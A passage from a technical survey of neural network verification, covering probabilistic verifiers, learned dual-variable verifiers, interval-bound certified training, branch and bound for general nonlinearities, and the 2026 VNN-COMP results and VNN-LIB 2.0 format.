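This condition requires the noise $\omega$ to average zero and limits how often it can be large. Adding an exponential term to the first penalty function makes it possible to use this condition. On a convolutional network with 9,972 neurons, the guaranteed AUC was 5.4% with bound propagation, 5.6% with linear penalties and 23.2% with the exponential term, which took about 16 minutes per image.

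Independence explains much of the gain. An attacker who can change each of 784 pixels by 0.04 can shift their sum by 31.4. With independent zero-mean noise within the same limits, the shift has a standard deviation of at most 1.12. The tail condition did not exclude any distributions, because any zero-mean noise between $-0.04$ and $0.04$ already satisfies it with $\sigma = 0.04$. Using that smaller value would have given a tighter bound for the same set of distributions.

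In an appendix, Berrada and colleagues propose but do not test a specification closer to Qin and colleagues' entropy requirement, that a classifier's average entropy should rise as its input gets noisier.

### Later verifiers

Several recent verifiers handle a narrower problem, in which the weights are fixed and the input noise has one known distribution. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies branch and bound to this problem. It splits on ReLUs and, for each case, uses linear bounds on the network to bound, from above and below, the probability that the case occurs and the output is safe. For example, if these bounds are 0.60 to 0.62 for one case and 0.36 to 0.37 for the other, the output is safe with probability between 0.96 and 0.99, which proves that it meets a threshold of 0.95.

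For convolutional CIFAR-10 networks with four hidden layers and 32 channels, the better variant of Wang and Tsiotras's method settled 33% of the problems within two minutes, compared with 3% for an earlier method without splitting. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have only five inputs, a verifier that splits the input space settled 92%, compared with 48% for theirs. Wang and Tsiotras prove their method sound and complete for ReLU networks, but in the experiments they estimated the probabilities by sampling. Their experimental results therefore hold with high statistical confidence, above 99.99% on nearly all problems, but are not strict proofs.

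Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, divide the input space into boxes and prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower bound on the probability of a safe output, and one minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper bound. The method uses random samples to estimate where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs lies, and cuts there. Bad samples can slow the method down but cannot make the bounds wrong. The paper reports speedups of up to 10 times over basic branch and bound.

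Wang and Tsiotras did not compare their method with the functional Lagrangian, and the two methods verify different properties. A high probability that the output is safe does not guarantee a low average softmax, because a minority of very confident draws can make the average high. Their method is exact in principle and handles convolutional networks, but it does not cover random weights or a whole set of possible noise distributions.

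When a network's weights are random, the choice of specification matters as much as the verifier. Wicker and colleagues ask how likely it is that one draw of the weights is safe for every input in the box. This is stricter than asking how likely a draw is to be safe at each input separately. If half of all draws fail at one input and the other half fail at another, no draw is safe everywhere, although at least half are safe at each input. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) uses the stricter definition and describes earlier bounds, which sampled regions of the weight space, as loose. Its method expands such regions step by step. On digit classifiers, it needed eight steps to reach a useful lower bound and at most 13 to reach its best one.

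Training can also make a random network easier to verify. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) does this for variational autoencoders. Their randomness enters only in the latent code between the encoder and decoder, so the method can reduce the problem to verified training of ordinary networks with fixed weights.

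## What does a verifier learn when it is trained with the network?

Verified training needs a provable bound for every training example at every step, so a method that takes seconds per image is too slow. In 2018, DeepMind researchers tried to compute bounds quickly with a second neural network, which they trained together with the first. Their method relies on the fact that a poor choice of dual variables makes the bound loose but never wrong.

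### Deriving the dual bound

Dvijotham and colleagues derived this bound in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*. They treated each linear step and each activation function as a separate layer, $x_{k+1} = h_k(x_k)$, and took a linear specification $F = c^\top x_K + d$. Interval bound propagation gives limits $l_k \le x_k \le u_k$ for every layer. The goal is to find the largest $F$ that the layer equations allow.

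The method drops the equations and adds one term to the objective for each of them. The term multiplies the amount by which the equation fails by a dual variable:

$$\zeta(\lambda) = \max_{l_k \le x_k \le u_k} \left[ c^\top x_K + d + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \lambda_k^\top \left(x_{k+1} - h_k(x_k)\right) \right].$$

This is an upper bound on the violation for every $\lambda$. A real run of the network satisfies every equation, so the added terms are all zero and the objective equals $F$.

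Without the equations, no constraint connects one layer to the next. Collecting the terms that contain each $x_k$ splits the problem into one piece per layer:

$$\zeta(\lambda) = d + \max_{x_0}\left[-\lambda_0^\top h_0(x_0)\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \max_{x_k}\left[\lambda_{k-1}^\top x_k - \lambda_k^\top h_k(x_k)\right] + \max_{x_K}\,(c + \lambda_{K-1})^\top x_K.$$

Each piece is easy to solve. If $h_k$ is linear, the maximum sets each neuron to its upper limit when its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit when it is negative. If $h_k$ is a ReLU, each neuron contributes $\mu z - \lambda \max(0, z)$, which is linear on either side of zero, so the verifier only has to check $l$, $u$ and 0. For example, with $z$ in $[-1, 1]$, $\mu = -0.5$ and $\lambda = -1$, the expression is $\max(0, z) - 0.5z$ and its maximum is 0.5. This gives $\max(0, z) \le 0.5z + 0.5$, which is the sloping edge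 of the triangle relaxation. Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the best dual variables give the same bound as Ehlers's linear program, which uses the triangle relaxation.

### Two copies of one input

Suppose that an input $x$ ranges over $[-1, 1]$, that a layer copies it twice, so that $a = x$ and $b = x$, and that the specification concerns $a - b$. The true maximum is 0. With one dual variable for each copy, the objective is

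$$a - b + \lambda_a(a - x) + \lambda_b(b - x) = (1 + \lambda_a)\,a + (\lambda_b - 1)\,b - (\lambda_a + \lambda_b)\,x.$$

All three variables range over $[-1, 1]$ independently, so the bound is the sum of the absolute values of the three coefficients.

| $(\lambda_a, \lambda_b)$ | From $a$ | From $b$ | From $x$ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
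| $(-1, 1)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, -1)$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Zero dual variables give the interval bound, which treats $a$ and $b$ as unrelated. The pair $(-1, 1)$ takes into account that they are equal. The last pair has the wrong signs and gives 4, which is worse than the interval bound but still a valid upper bound on 0. Because $\zeta$ is convex in $\lambda$, small descent steps lead towards the best bound.

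### A second network that outputs the dual variables

Taking many such steps for every image would slow training down. In *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018) observed that the minimisation problems for different images have much in common, so a network could learn to predict their solutions. This approach is called amortisation because it spreads the computation needed to find good dual variables over all the training examples.

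Their method, predictor-verifier training, uses two networks. The predictor classifies the image. The verifier receives the predictor's neuron values on the unaltered image, together with the correct label, and outputs all the dual variables. The formula for $\zeta$ then turns these into a bound. Both networks minimise the same loss,

$$(1 - \kappa)\,\ell(\text{prediction}, y) + \kappa \log\left(1 + \zeta\right),$$

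where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\kappa$ is the weight on the specification. As printed, the second term is undefined when $\zeta \le -1$, which is when the proof succeeds by a wide margin. They probably meant $\log(1 + e^{\zeta})$, which is always defined. Each training step adjusts the verifier to tighten the bound and the predictor to fit the data and become easier to verify.

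An untrained verifier outputs arbitrary dual variables, like the pair $(1, -1)$ above. Its bounds may be too loose to prove anything, but they are always sound, because the formula for $\zeta$ gives a valid bound whatever the verifier outputs. An earlier dual formulation by Kolter and Wong requires the dual variables to satisfy constraints, which a network's approximate output could violate.

The verifier therefore learns how to compute bounds, while people choose the properties to check by fixing $c$ and $d$ before training starts. According to the paper, monotonicity and "never predict this unsafe label" fit the same linear form, but all its experiments concern norm-bounded robustness. Learning specifications from human feedback, one of the goals in DeepMind's 2019 post, is a separate problem.

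Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues tried three designs for the verifier:

- The constant verifier always outputs zero and has nothing to learn.
- The direct verifier predicts each layer's dual variables from that layer's neuron values and the label, using two small linear layers with a ReLU between them.
- The backward-forward verifier first passes information from the last layer to the first, then predicts the dual variables from the first layer to the last.

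The third design imitates dynamic programming. Each piece of $\zeta$ contains only the dual variables of neighbouring layers, so in principle a backward pass that records how good each choice is, followed by a forward pass that makes the choices, could find the best dual variables. The functions that the backward pass would need to record may have no closed form, so small networks approximate them.

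### What the learned verifier gained

The results use provable error, which is the percentage of test images not proved robust, or 100% minus the verification bound. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers. Adversarial training, the usual defense that gives no proof of robustness, trains a network on attacked images.

| Data and radius | Training method | Clean error | Error under attack | Provable error |
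|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 0.60% | 4.66% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 1.20% | 2.87% | 4.44% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | Adversarial | 7.04% | 23.63% | 100% |
| | Kolter and Wong | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 16.59% | 33.14% | 37.56% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.03 | Adversarial | 39.00% | 68.08% | 100% |
| | Predictor-verifier | 51.36% | 67.28% | 73.33% |

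The researchers believed they had the first non-trivial provable bound on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives a 90% error, but their network misclassified more than half of the unaltered images. On SVHN, the adversarially trained network resisted attacks much better than the provable one. The 100% entries are due to weakness in the verifier as well as in the networks, since Dathathri and colleagues later used a semidefinite method to prove that a digit classifier trained only to resist attacks was robust on most test images.

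Predictor-verifier training matched Kolter and Wong's MNIST result in 6 minutes, compared with their 5 hours. Its developers put the speedup at roughly 25 times after allowing for a faster graphics processor. The method took 20 minutes to reach its own best result.

A second experiment compared the three designs with $\kappa = 1$, which puts all the weight on the specification.

| Verifier | MNIST, provable error | SVHN, clean error | SVHN, provable error | CIFAR-10, clean error | CIFAR-10, provable error |
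|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5.00% | 24.80% | 45.92% | 60.12% | 72.21% |
| Direct | 4.44% | 22.50% | 42.93% | 59.38% | 70.79% |
| Backward-forward | 4.72% | 16.59% | 41.52% | 58.89% | 71.36% |

The constant verifier outputs zero dual variables, so it amounts to interval bounds. Compared with it, the learned verifier reduced provable error by only 0.56 points on MNIST and 1.42 points on CIFAR-10. The constant verifier's provable error on MNIST is 5.00%, which is lower than Kolter and Wong's 5.82%, so more than half of the improvement over their method came without a learned verifier. The comparison doesn't include the spread between training runs, which makes such small differences hard to interpret.

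SVHN is the exception. On it, the backward-forward verifier cut the clean error by about 8 points and the provable error by 4.4, even though its predicted dual variables were far from the best ones. The same network had a provable error of 41.52% with the predicted dual variables and 37.56% after full verification, so the predictions alone would not have beaten Kolter and Wong's 40.67%.

### Interval bounds without a learned verifier

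Later in 2018, Gowal and colleagues dropped the second network and trained with interval bounds alone. Their loss uses worst-case logits, which set the true label's logit to its lower limit and every other logit to its upper limit. If the true logit lies in $[2, 4]$ and the only other logit in $[1, 3]$, the worst-case logits are 2 and 3. The softmax then gives the true label a probability of 27%, so the loss is high even if the network classifies the image correctly. Training lowers this loss by separating the intervals.

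One refinement makes the bounds tighter with almost no extra computation. It combines the specification with the last linear layer and bounds the result directly, instead of computing an interval for each logit. In the dual formula, this is the same as setting $\lambda_{K-1} = -c$ and all other dual variables to zero. In the example with two copies, $c = (1, -1)$, so the refinement gives the pair $(-1, 1)$ and the exact answer without a network having to learn the pair.

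Training against interval bounds from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues begin with a radius of zero and raise it slowly, while increasing the weight on the specification from zero to one half. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, this reduced the provable error to 2.23%, from 4.44% for predictor-verifier training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (about 0.031), the provable error was 67.96%. Larger networks and an exact solver for the final check also contributed to these gains. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to $64 \times 64$ pixels, the provable error at 1/255 was 93.87%, against 99.9% for random guessing.

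Since training itself tightens the interval bounds, Gowal and colleagues concluded that tighter relaxations are "not necessary".

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and measured the share of test images proved robust at a radius of 0.3. Intervals, the loosest relaxation, gave 86.8%, while CROWN, the tightest, which bounds each neuron between two straight lines, gave 70.2%. Jovanović and colleagues also prove that a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well if training always found the best possible weights, so CROWN's lower result must come from the search for weights.

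Jovanović and colleagues attribute it to two properties of the training loss. The first is discontinuity. For a ReLU whose input $z$ ranges over $[l, u]$, CROWN uses the lower line $h \ge 0$ when $-l \ge u$, and $h \ge z$ otherwise. On the interval $[-1, 1]$ it uses $h \ge 0$. If a tiny change in a weight moves the upper limit to 1.01, the line becomes $h \ge z$, and its value at $z = -1$ drops from 0 to $-1$. The loss can then jump, and the gradient before the jump does not reflect it. The second property is sensitivity: the loss bends sharply as the weights change. Interval bounds are continuous and not sensitive. The researchers tried to repair the other relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

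Interval bounds are very loose early in training. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts by bounding the final output with CROWN and the earlier layers with intervals, then gradually switches to intervals alone. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss so that training can use tight relaxations, whose loss surfaces are otherwise rough.

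### Verified training in 2026

Most leading methods still use interval bounds, but they combine them with adversarial training. MTL-IBP adds a weighted interval loss to the ordinary loss on attacked images. SABR finds an attacked image and propagates intervals only for a small box around it. Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Verification is still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

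Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the adversarial part. Their method, AD-CERT, first trains a teacher network to resist attacks. A second network then learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities on attacked images, with an interval loss added to keep it verifiable. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the teacher classified 73.55% of clean images correctly and withstood a strong attack on 41.99%, but the verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The second network's clean accuracy was about 20 points lower, but its robustness was proved on 35.84% of images.

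Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, asked how much of the reported progress came from better methods and how much from better tuning. They gave each method 300 training runs and looked for the best combinations of clean accuracy and provable accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a proof. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, except for the first row, which uses a slightly smaller radius of 0.03.

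| Method | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor-verifier training, 2018 | 48.64% | 26.67% |
| Interval bounds, 2018 | – | 32.04% |
| Interval bounds, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| SABR, retuned by Kaulen and colleagues | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet, as reported by Melis and colleagues | 54.84% | 40.39% |

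For ReLU networks, provable accuracy has risen by less than 4 percentage points since the first interval-trained networks. The 2018 interval training method, when retuned, comes within half a point of the newest method. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbation radii has stalled. SortNet does better, but it is a different architecture whose output can never change by more than its input does.

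At the smaller radius of 2/255, the newer methods are clearly better. Retuned interval training reached a provable accuracy of 55.99%, compared with 64.44% for retuned SABR and 65.08% for AD-CERT. SABR and AD-CERT were also about 10 percentage points more accurate on clean images.

AD-CERT's lead over other methods is small, and retuning can reverse it. On TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT has the best provable accuracy at 1/255, 28.19% compared with 27.73% for MTL-IBP. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned MTL-IBP, it reached 30.67% on the same architecture, with nearly the same clean accuracy as AD-CERT.

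All of the retuned figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on the test images, as is common in the field. When they chose settings on separate images, the results were almost always worse. *BernBRS* (2026), which trains image classifiers with the interval loss, has the same weakness because it raises or lowers the radius after each pass through the data based on the provable accuracy on the first 2,000 test images.

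### Whether learned bounds have returned

The learned verifier does not appear to have a direct successor. Later dual verifiers optimise the dual variables separately for each problem. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Hayase and colleagues, 2022) does this too, and replaces the boxes around each layer with zonotopes, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched and tilted. In the example with two copies, the box around $(a, b)$ is a square, while the zonotope is the diagonal line $a = b$. Over that line, the bound is exactly 0 even when the dual variables are zero.

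Amortisation may have lost out to other methods for several reasons. During training, interval bounds take less computation, and the learned verifier improved little on them. After training, a verifier has more time per image, and the SVHN results show that the extra optimisation helps. A learned verifier would also need retraining for every new network, because it depends on that network's neuron values.

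Researchers are using learning again, in a weaker form, to tune a verifier's settings. Kaulen and colleagues describe work that does this automatically for α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with branch and bound. As with dual variables, a bad setting can slow the verifier or loosen its bounds, but it cannot make a proof wrong.

### Verified training for other properties

Researchers have used verified training for cost-sensitive robustness, stable controllers and variational autoencoders. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies interval bounds to training. It keeps a lower and an upper limit for each weight, which together contain every value the weight could take if, for example, an attacker had altered some of the training data. The basic interval operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones. The resulting certificates concern data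 poisoning, the removal of training examples and differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the model.

Interval training suits robustness, which compares logits with one another, better than physical laws, which compare the output with the input. Interval bounds lose the link between output and input, just as they lose the link between two copies of one input. When the weight in Qin and colleagues' pendulum is level with the pivot and turning at 5 radians per second, the energy in a box of radius 0.02 around that state ranges from 2.78 to 3.48 joules per kilogram. Even if a network predicted the motion perfectly and always removed 2% of the energy, interval bounds would compare the largest output energy, 3.41, with the smallest input energy, 2.78, and allow a gain of 0.63, so training would penalise a perfect model.

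Smaller boxes reduce this error, as they did when Shi and colleagues trained controllers. Dual variables can also restore the link, so a learned verifier might help more with such specifications than it did with robustness. Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues planned to extend their method to more complex specifications, but no published work seems to test a learned verifier on a specification that compares the output with the input.

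## How large a network and how complex a property can be verified in 2026?

Qin and colleagues derived a separate relaxation for each kind of specification, then gave it to a solver together with the relaxed network. With most current verifiers, users instead write the formula $F$ as extra layers at the end of the network, and one program computes bounds for the combined network.

### Bounding the network and the formula together

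A computation graph records the elementary operations in a calculation, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, and which results feed into which. A neural network can be written as such a graph, and so can a formula for energy or expected cost. Joining the two graphs gives a longer one whose only output is $F$.

The usual way to bound this graph is linear bound propagation, the method behind CROWN. It works backwards from $F$ to the input. At each nonlinear operation, it replaces the function with a straight line, which lies above the function if a larger value would raise $F$ and below it if a larger value would lower $F$. The result is a single linear formula in the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute.

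Take Bollig's three-neuron network again, with output $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$, both inputs in $[-1, 1]$, and the specification $y^2 \le x_1^2 + 4$. The extra layers compute two squares and subtract them. Working backwards gives

$$F = y^2 - x_1^2 - 4 \;\le\; (y + 2) + (t^2 - 2t\,x_1) - 4 \;\le\; \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2t\right) x_1 + t^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The first step replaces $y^2$ with its chord over $[-1, 2]$ and $-x_1^2$ with its tangent at a point $t$. The interval for $y$ comes from an earlier pass that treats $y$ as the output. The second step uses the triangle bound $y \le x_1/2 + 3/2$. With $t = 0$ the maximum is exactly 0, which only just proves the specification. With $t = 1/4$ the $x_1$ term vanishes and the bound is $-7/16$, the same value the convex relaxation gave earlier. Every $t$ gives a valid bound, so the program can improve $t$ by gradient steps, as a dual verifier does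 with its dual variables.

*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extended the method to general computation graphs. In its software, auto_LiRPA, the user defines the forward calculation and the program derives the bounds, much as training software derives gradients. A new specification needs new mathematics only if it contains an operation whose linear bounds have not yet been derived.

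This convenience reduces precision somewhat. Each operation gets its own linear bounds, so on the earlier example $-(ab + bc + ca)$ they do no better than the McCormick inequalities, which give an upper bound of 3 where the true maximum is 1. Splitting the range of $a$ at zero lowers the bound to 2 in both halves, and further splits lower it more.

### Where to split a curve

Splitting a ReLU at zero makes it linear on each side, but splitting an exponential only narrows the gap between the curve and its chord. Cutting $[0, 3]$ in half reduces the largest gap from 6.4 to 0.6 on $[0, 1.5]$ and 2.8 on $[1.5, 3]$, where the curve bends more. Cutting at about 1.85 instead gives largest gaps of 1.2 on the left and 1.9 on the right.

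Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, built these choices into a method called GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB picks the split point $p$ that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two pieces:

$$\int_l^p \left(\text{upper}_1 - \text{lower}_1\right) dx + \int_p^u \left(\text{upper}_2 - \text{lower}_2\right) dx.$$

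For the exponential on $[0, 3]$, this area is smallest near 1.85. GenBaB finds this minimizing point in advance for many pairs of limits and stores the results in a lookup table. It builds the table once per network, which took from 49 seconds for sigmoid networks to about 13 minutes for networks with multiplications.

The verifier must also decide which neuron to split. Recomputing the full bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates it. During the first pass, it stores linear bounds that express each neuron directly in terms of the input. For each candidate, it then updates only the operations that the neuron feeds into and uses the stored bounds to express the result in terms of the input. An older rule for ReLU networks went back only one layer and ignored the remaining linear terms.

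The tests used CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1/255, with 300 seconds per problem. Shi, Jin and their co-authors first removed the problems that plain CROWN could prove or an attack could refute, so the numbers below count proofs on hard cases.

| Network | Problems | Proved without splitting | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 100, sine | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 layers of 100, sigmoid | 100 | 28 | 58 |
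| 4 layers of 100, GeLU (a smooth relative of the ReLU) | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network), 32 neurons | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 49 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 56 |

DeepT, an earlier verifier made for transformers, proved none of the 67 problems in the fifth row and 1 of the 69 in the last row. PROVER, made for recurrent networks, proved 8 of the 100 LSTM problems.

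Most of the gain comes from choosing the right neuron to split. On the sine network, an adapted version of the older rule, splitting at the midpoint, proved 9 problems. GenBaB's rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and its choice of split points raised it to 60. Splitting curved functions matters less when a network also contains ReLUs. On the one-layer transformer with three heads, splitting only the ReLUs proved 47 of the 49 problems.

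The same holds for GenBaB's test of a nonlinear specification on 23 power-grid problems. The network proposes an operating plan for given demands, and extra layers with sines, squares and products compute how far the plan violates the grid's constraints. An attack found a violation in one problem, and GenBaB proved the other 22. It proved 21 when it split only the ReLUs, using the same rule for choosing neurons, and 16 without any splitting.

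### The 2026 competition

The broadest evidence on current verifiers comes from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report results for 13 tools run on cloud computers of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool solves it by proving that the network meets the specification or by producing a valid counterexample. The main ("regular") track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, and an extended track had six benchmarks with 245.

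α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems in the regular track, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92% and gave no wrong answers there, although its two developers wrote it in two months, mostly by instructing an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. PyRAT solved 79%, NeuralSAT 78% and NNV 59%. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then linear bounds without any splitting. It solved 46%, so nearly half of the problems need little of the machinery developed since 2018.

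Of the 24 benchmarks, 11 ask whether a label, or a detected object, survives a change to the input. This group includes changes other than a box around the original image, such as a shear or a small camera movement. Another eight ask only for other properties:

| Benchmark | Property | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Average time limit | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
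| acasxu | Rules for collision-avoidance advice | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 min | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| cersyve | A controlled system stays safe | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 1.5 min | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| lsnc_relu | A Lyapunov function decreases | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0.5 min | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| linearizenn | A controller stays close to a linear model | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 min | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| tllverifybench | The output stays on one side of a threshold | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 10 min | 100% | 100% | 100% |
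| nn4sys | Limits on prediction error, monotonicity | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 2 min | 100% | 95% | 84% |
| cgan | A generated image shows a car at the requested distance | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| ml4acopf | Constraints of a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 10 min | 99% | 96% | 58% |

A ninth benchmark, on the remaining life of aircraft parts, combines robustness with monotonicity and if-then rules. Another takes problems from older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu, and rewrites their networks to make them harder to verify. Two more are synthetic tests for catching faulty verifiers, and the last, on malware classifiers, has no description.

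Only ml4acopf, the power-grid benchmark, clearly has a specification that is curved in the network's outputs. The stability and safety benchmarks also have formulas built into the network, but their proposers used only ReLUs. In lsnc_relu, for example, they trained a small ReLU network to approximate a drone's physics. A proof about that network does not cover a real drone, whose motion differs from the approximation.

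In the cgan benchmark, by contrast, the extra layers are a second neural network that uses the generated picture to estimate the car's distance, because nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a car 20 metres away". The proof shows that this estimate is close to the requested distance, so the generator can pass with a wrong image if the estimate is wrong.

### Robustness is now the harder group

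The next table shows each tool's average share of solved problems across the benchmarks in each group. Each benchmark counts equally, so the largest, with 1,080 problems, does not dominate the average. A benchmark on which a tool solved nothing counts as 0%.

| Tool | 11 robustness benchmarks | 8 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 86% | 99% |
| Vibecheck | 81% | 98% |
| NeuralSAT | 68% | 76% |
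| PyRAT | 64% | 79% |
| SuperSimple | 28% | 20% |

α,β-CROWN left 209 problems in the regular track unsolved, and 206 of them were about robustness. This does not mean that robustness is a harder property in itself. Six of the eight other benchmarks have at most six inputs. A verifier can cut such a small input box into pieces until simple bounds suffice, which is not possible with the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR image. SuperSimple, which never splits anything, does worse on the other properties than on robustness.

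The proposers also chose the problems differently. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks leave out problems that plain linear bounds can prove. A benchmark of networks with verified training has 60 problems, including 18 that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the 60, with time limits averaging six minutes. For traffic-sign networks whose weights are nearly all $+1$ or $-1$, no tool proved any property, and α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the problems, all by finding counterexamples.

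The power-grid result is the strongest evidence of progress among the other properties. The power-grid networks have up to 402 inputs and their constraints contain sines and products, yet α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 problems and refuted six. SuperSimple solved 25%. However, the proposers tuned the thresholds so that a simple attack would not easily succeed, and their input changes do not exactly follow physical laws.

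The table above leaves out the tool ACT because one of its results in the robustness group is hard to believe. ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other tool proved more than 123. It solved only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 problems and gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The competition can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, which was less likely here because the proposers had already removed the problems on which a strong attack succeeded.

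### What a problem file can express

Benchmark proposers used extra layers partly because the competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, could not express the properties they wanted. For linearizenn, the allowed output depends on the input, so the proposers added a connection that copies the input to the output. The power-grid proposers put their formulas into the network because the language has no sine function.

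The first version of VNN-LIB assumed one network with one input list and one output list. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, add four things:

- several networks in one problem, or several copies of the same network
- networks with more than one input or output, such as an image together with data about it
- conditions on neurons inside the network
- a stated number type for every input and output

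Monotonicity shows what this changes. In the new version, a user can write it directly, as a description of a counterexample:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The last three lines describe two inputs that differ only in the first feature, where the one with the higher value gets the lower score. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the network is monotonic in that feature. A real file would also limit each input feature to a range. Previously, the user had to merge two copies into one large network. The merged file differed from the one in use and did not specify that the copies were identical. With the `equal-to` line, the solver can reuse bounds from one copy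 for the other. A similar line, `isomorphic-to`, covers two networks with the same structure and different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

Roy and colleagues keep the first version's arithmetic, which is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. That is enough to write the pendulum's energy inequality. A limit on expected label distance needs exponentials, so the user still has to add a softmax layer to the network, which makes the condition linear in the probabilities. Entropy needs a logarithm as well as exponentials. Most of the specifications in Qin and colleagues' paper therefore still need extra layers.

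Version 2.0 also defines precisely what a problem file means. The first version had no formal grammar, and tools accepted incompatible variants of it. Roy and colleagues define the grammar, the types and the meaning of a query, and use the proof assistant Agda to check that the definitions are consistent. By declaring a file's numbers as `real`, its author explicitly permits the solver to ignore rounding.

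All 24 regular benchmarks in the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 file, and tools used the old format when they could not read something in the new one. Four benchmarks in the extended track exist only in the new format. On one that compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 problems, 46 of them with proofs. PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck 38. On a monotonicity benchmark, also for ACAS Xu, four tools found counterexamples to all 50 problems, so the results do not show how well the tools can prove monotonicity.

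A third set of 50 problems has a name that describes it as a nonlinear problem in adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of them, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples for 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one problem has both a proof and a counterexample. The organisers penalised neither result. Their rules allow this when a counterexample meets the output conditions only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, which is the likely explanation here.

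### Weights, videos and graphs

Some verifiers extend the kinds of network and input set instead of the formula. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe the latest version of NNV, a MATLAB tool that follows sets of values forwards through the network. It represents them as star sets:

$$\left\{\, c + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i \;:\; P\alpha \le q \,\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a centre, the $v_i$ are directions, and the linear inequalities limit how far the set extends in each combination of directions. In the earlier example of two copies of one input, the star has centre $(0, 0)$, the single direction $(1, 1)$ and the condition $|\alpha| \le 1$, and it keeps the copies equal, as a zonotope does. A star's image under a linear layer can be computed exactly, but a ReLU requires splitting the star or approximating its image.

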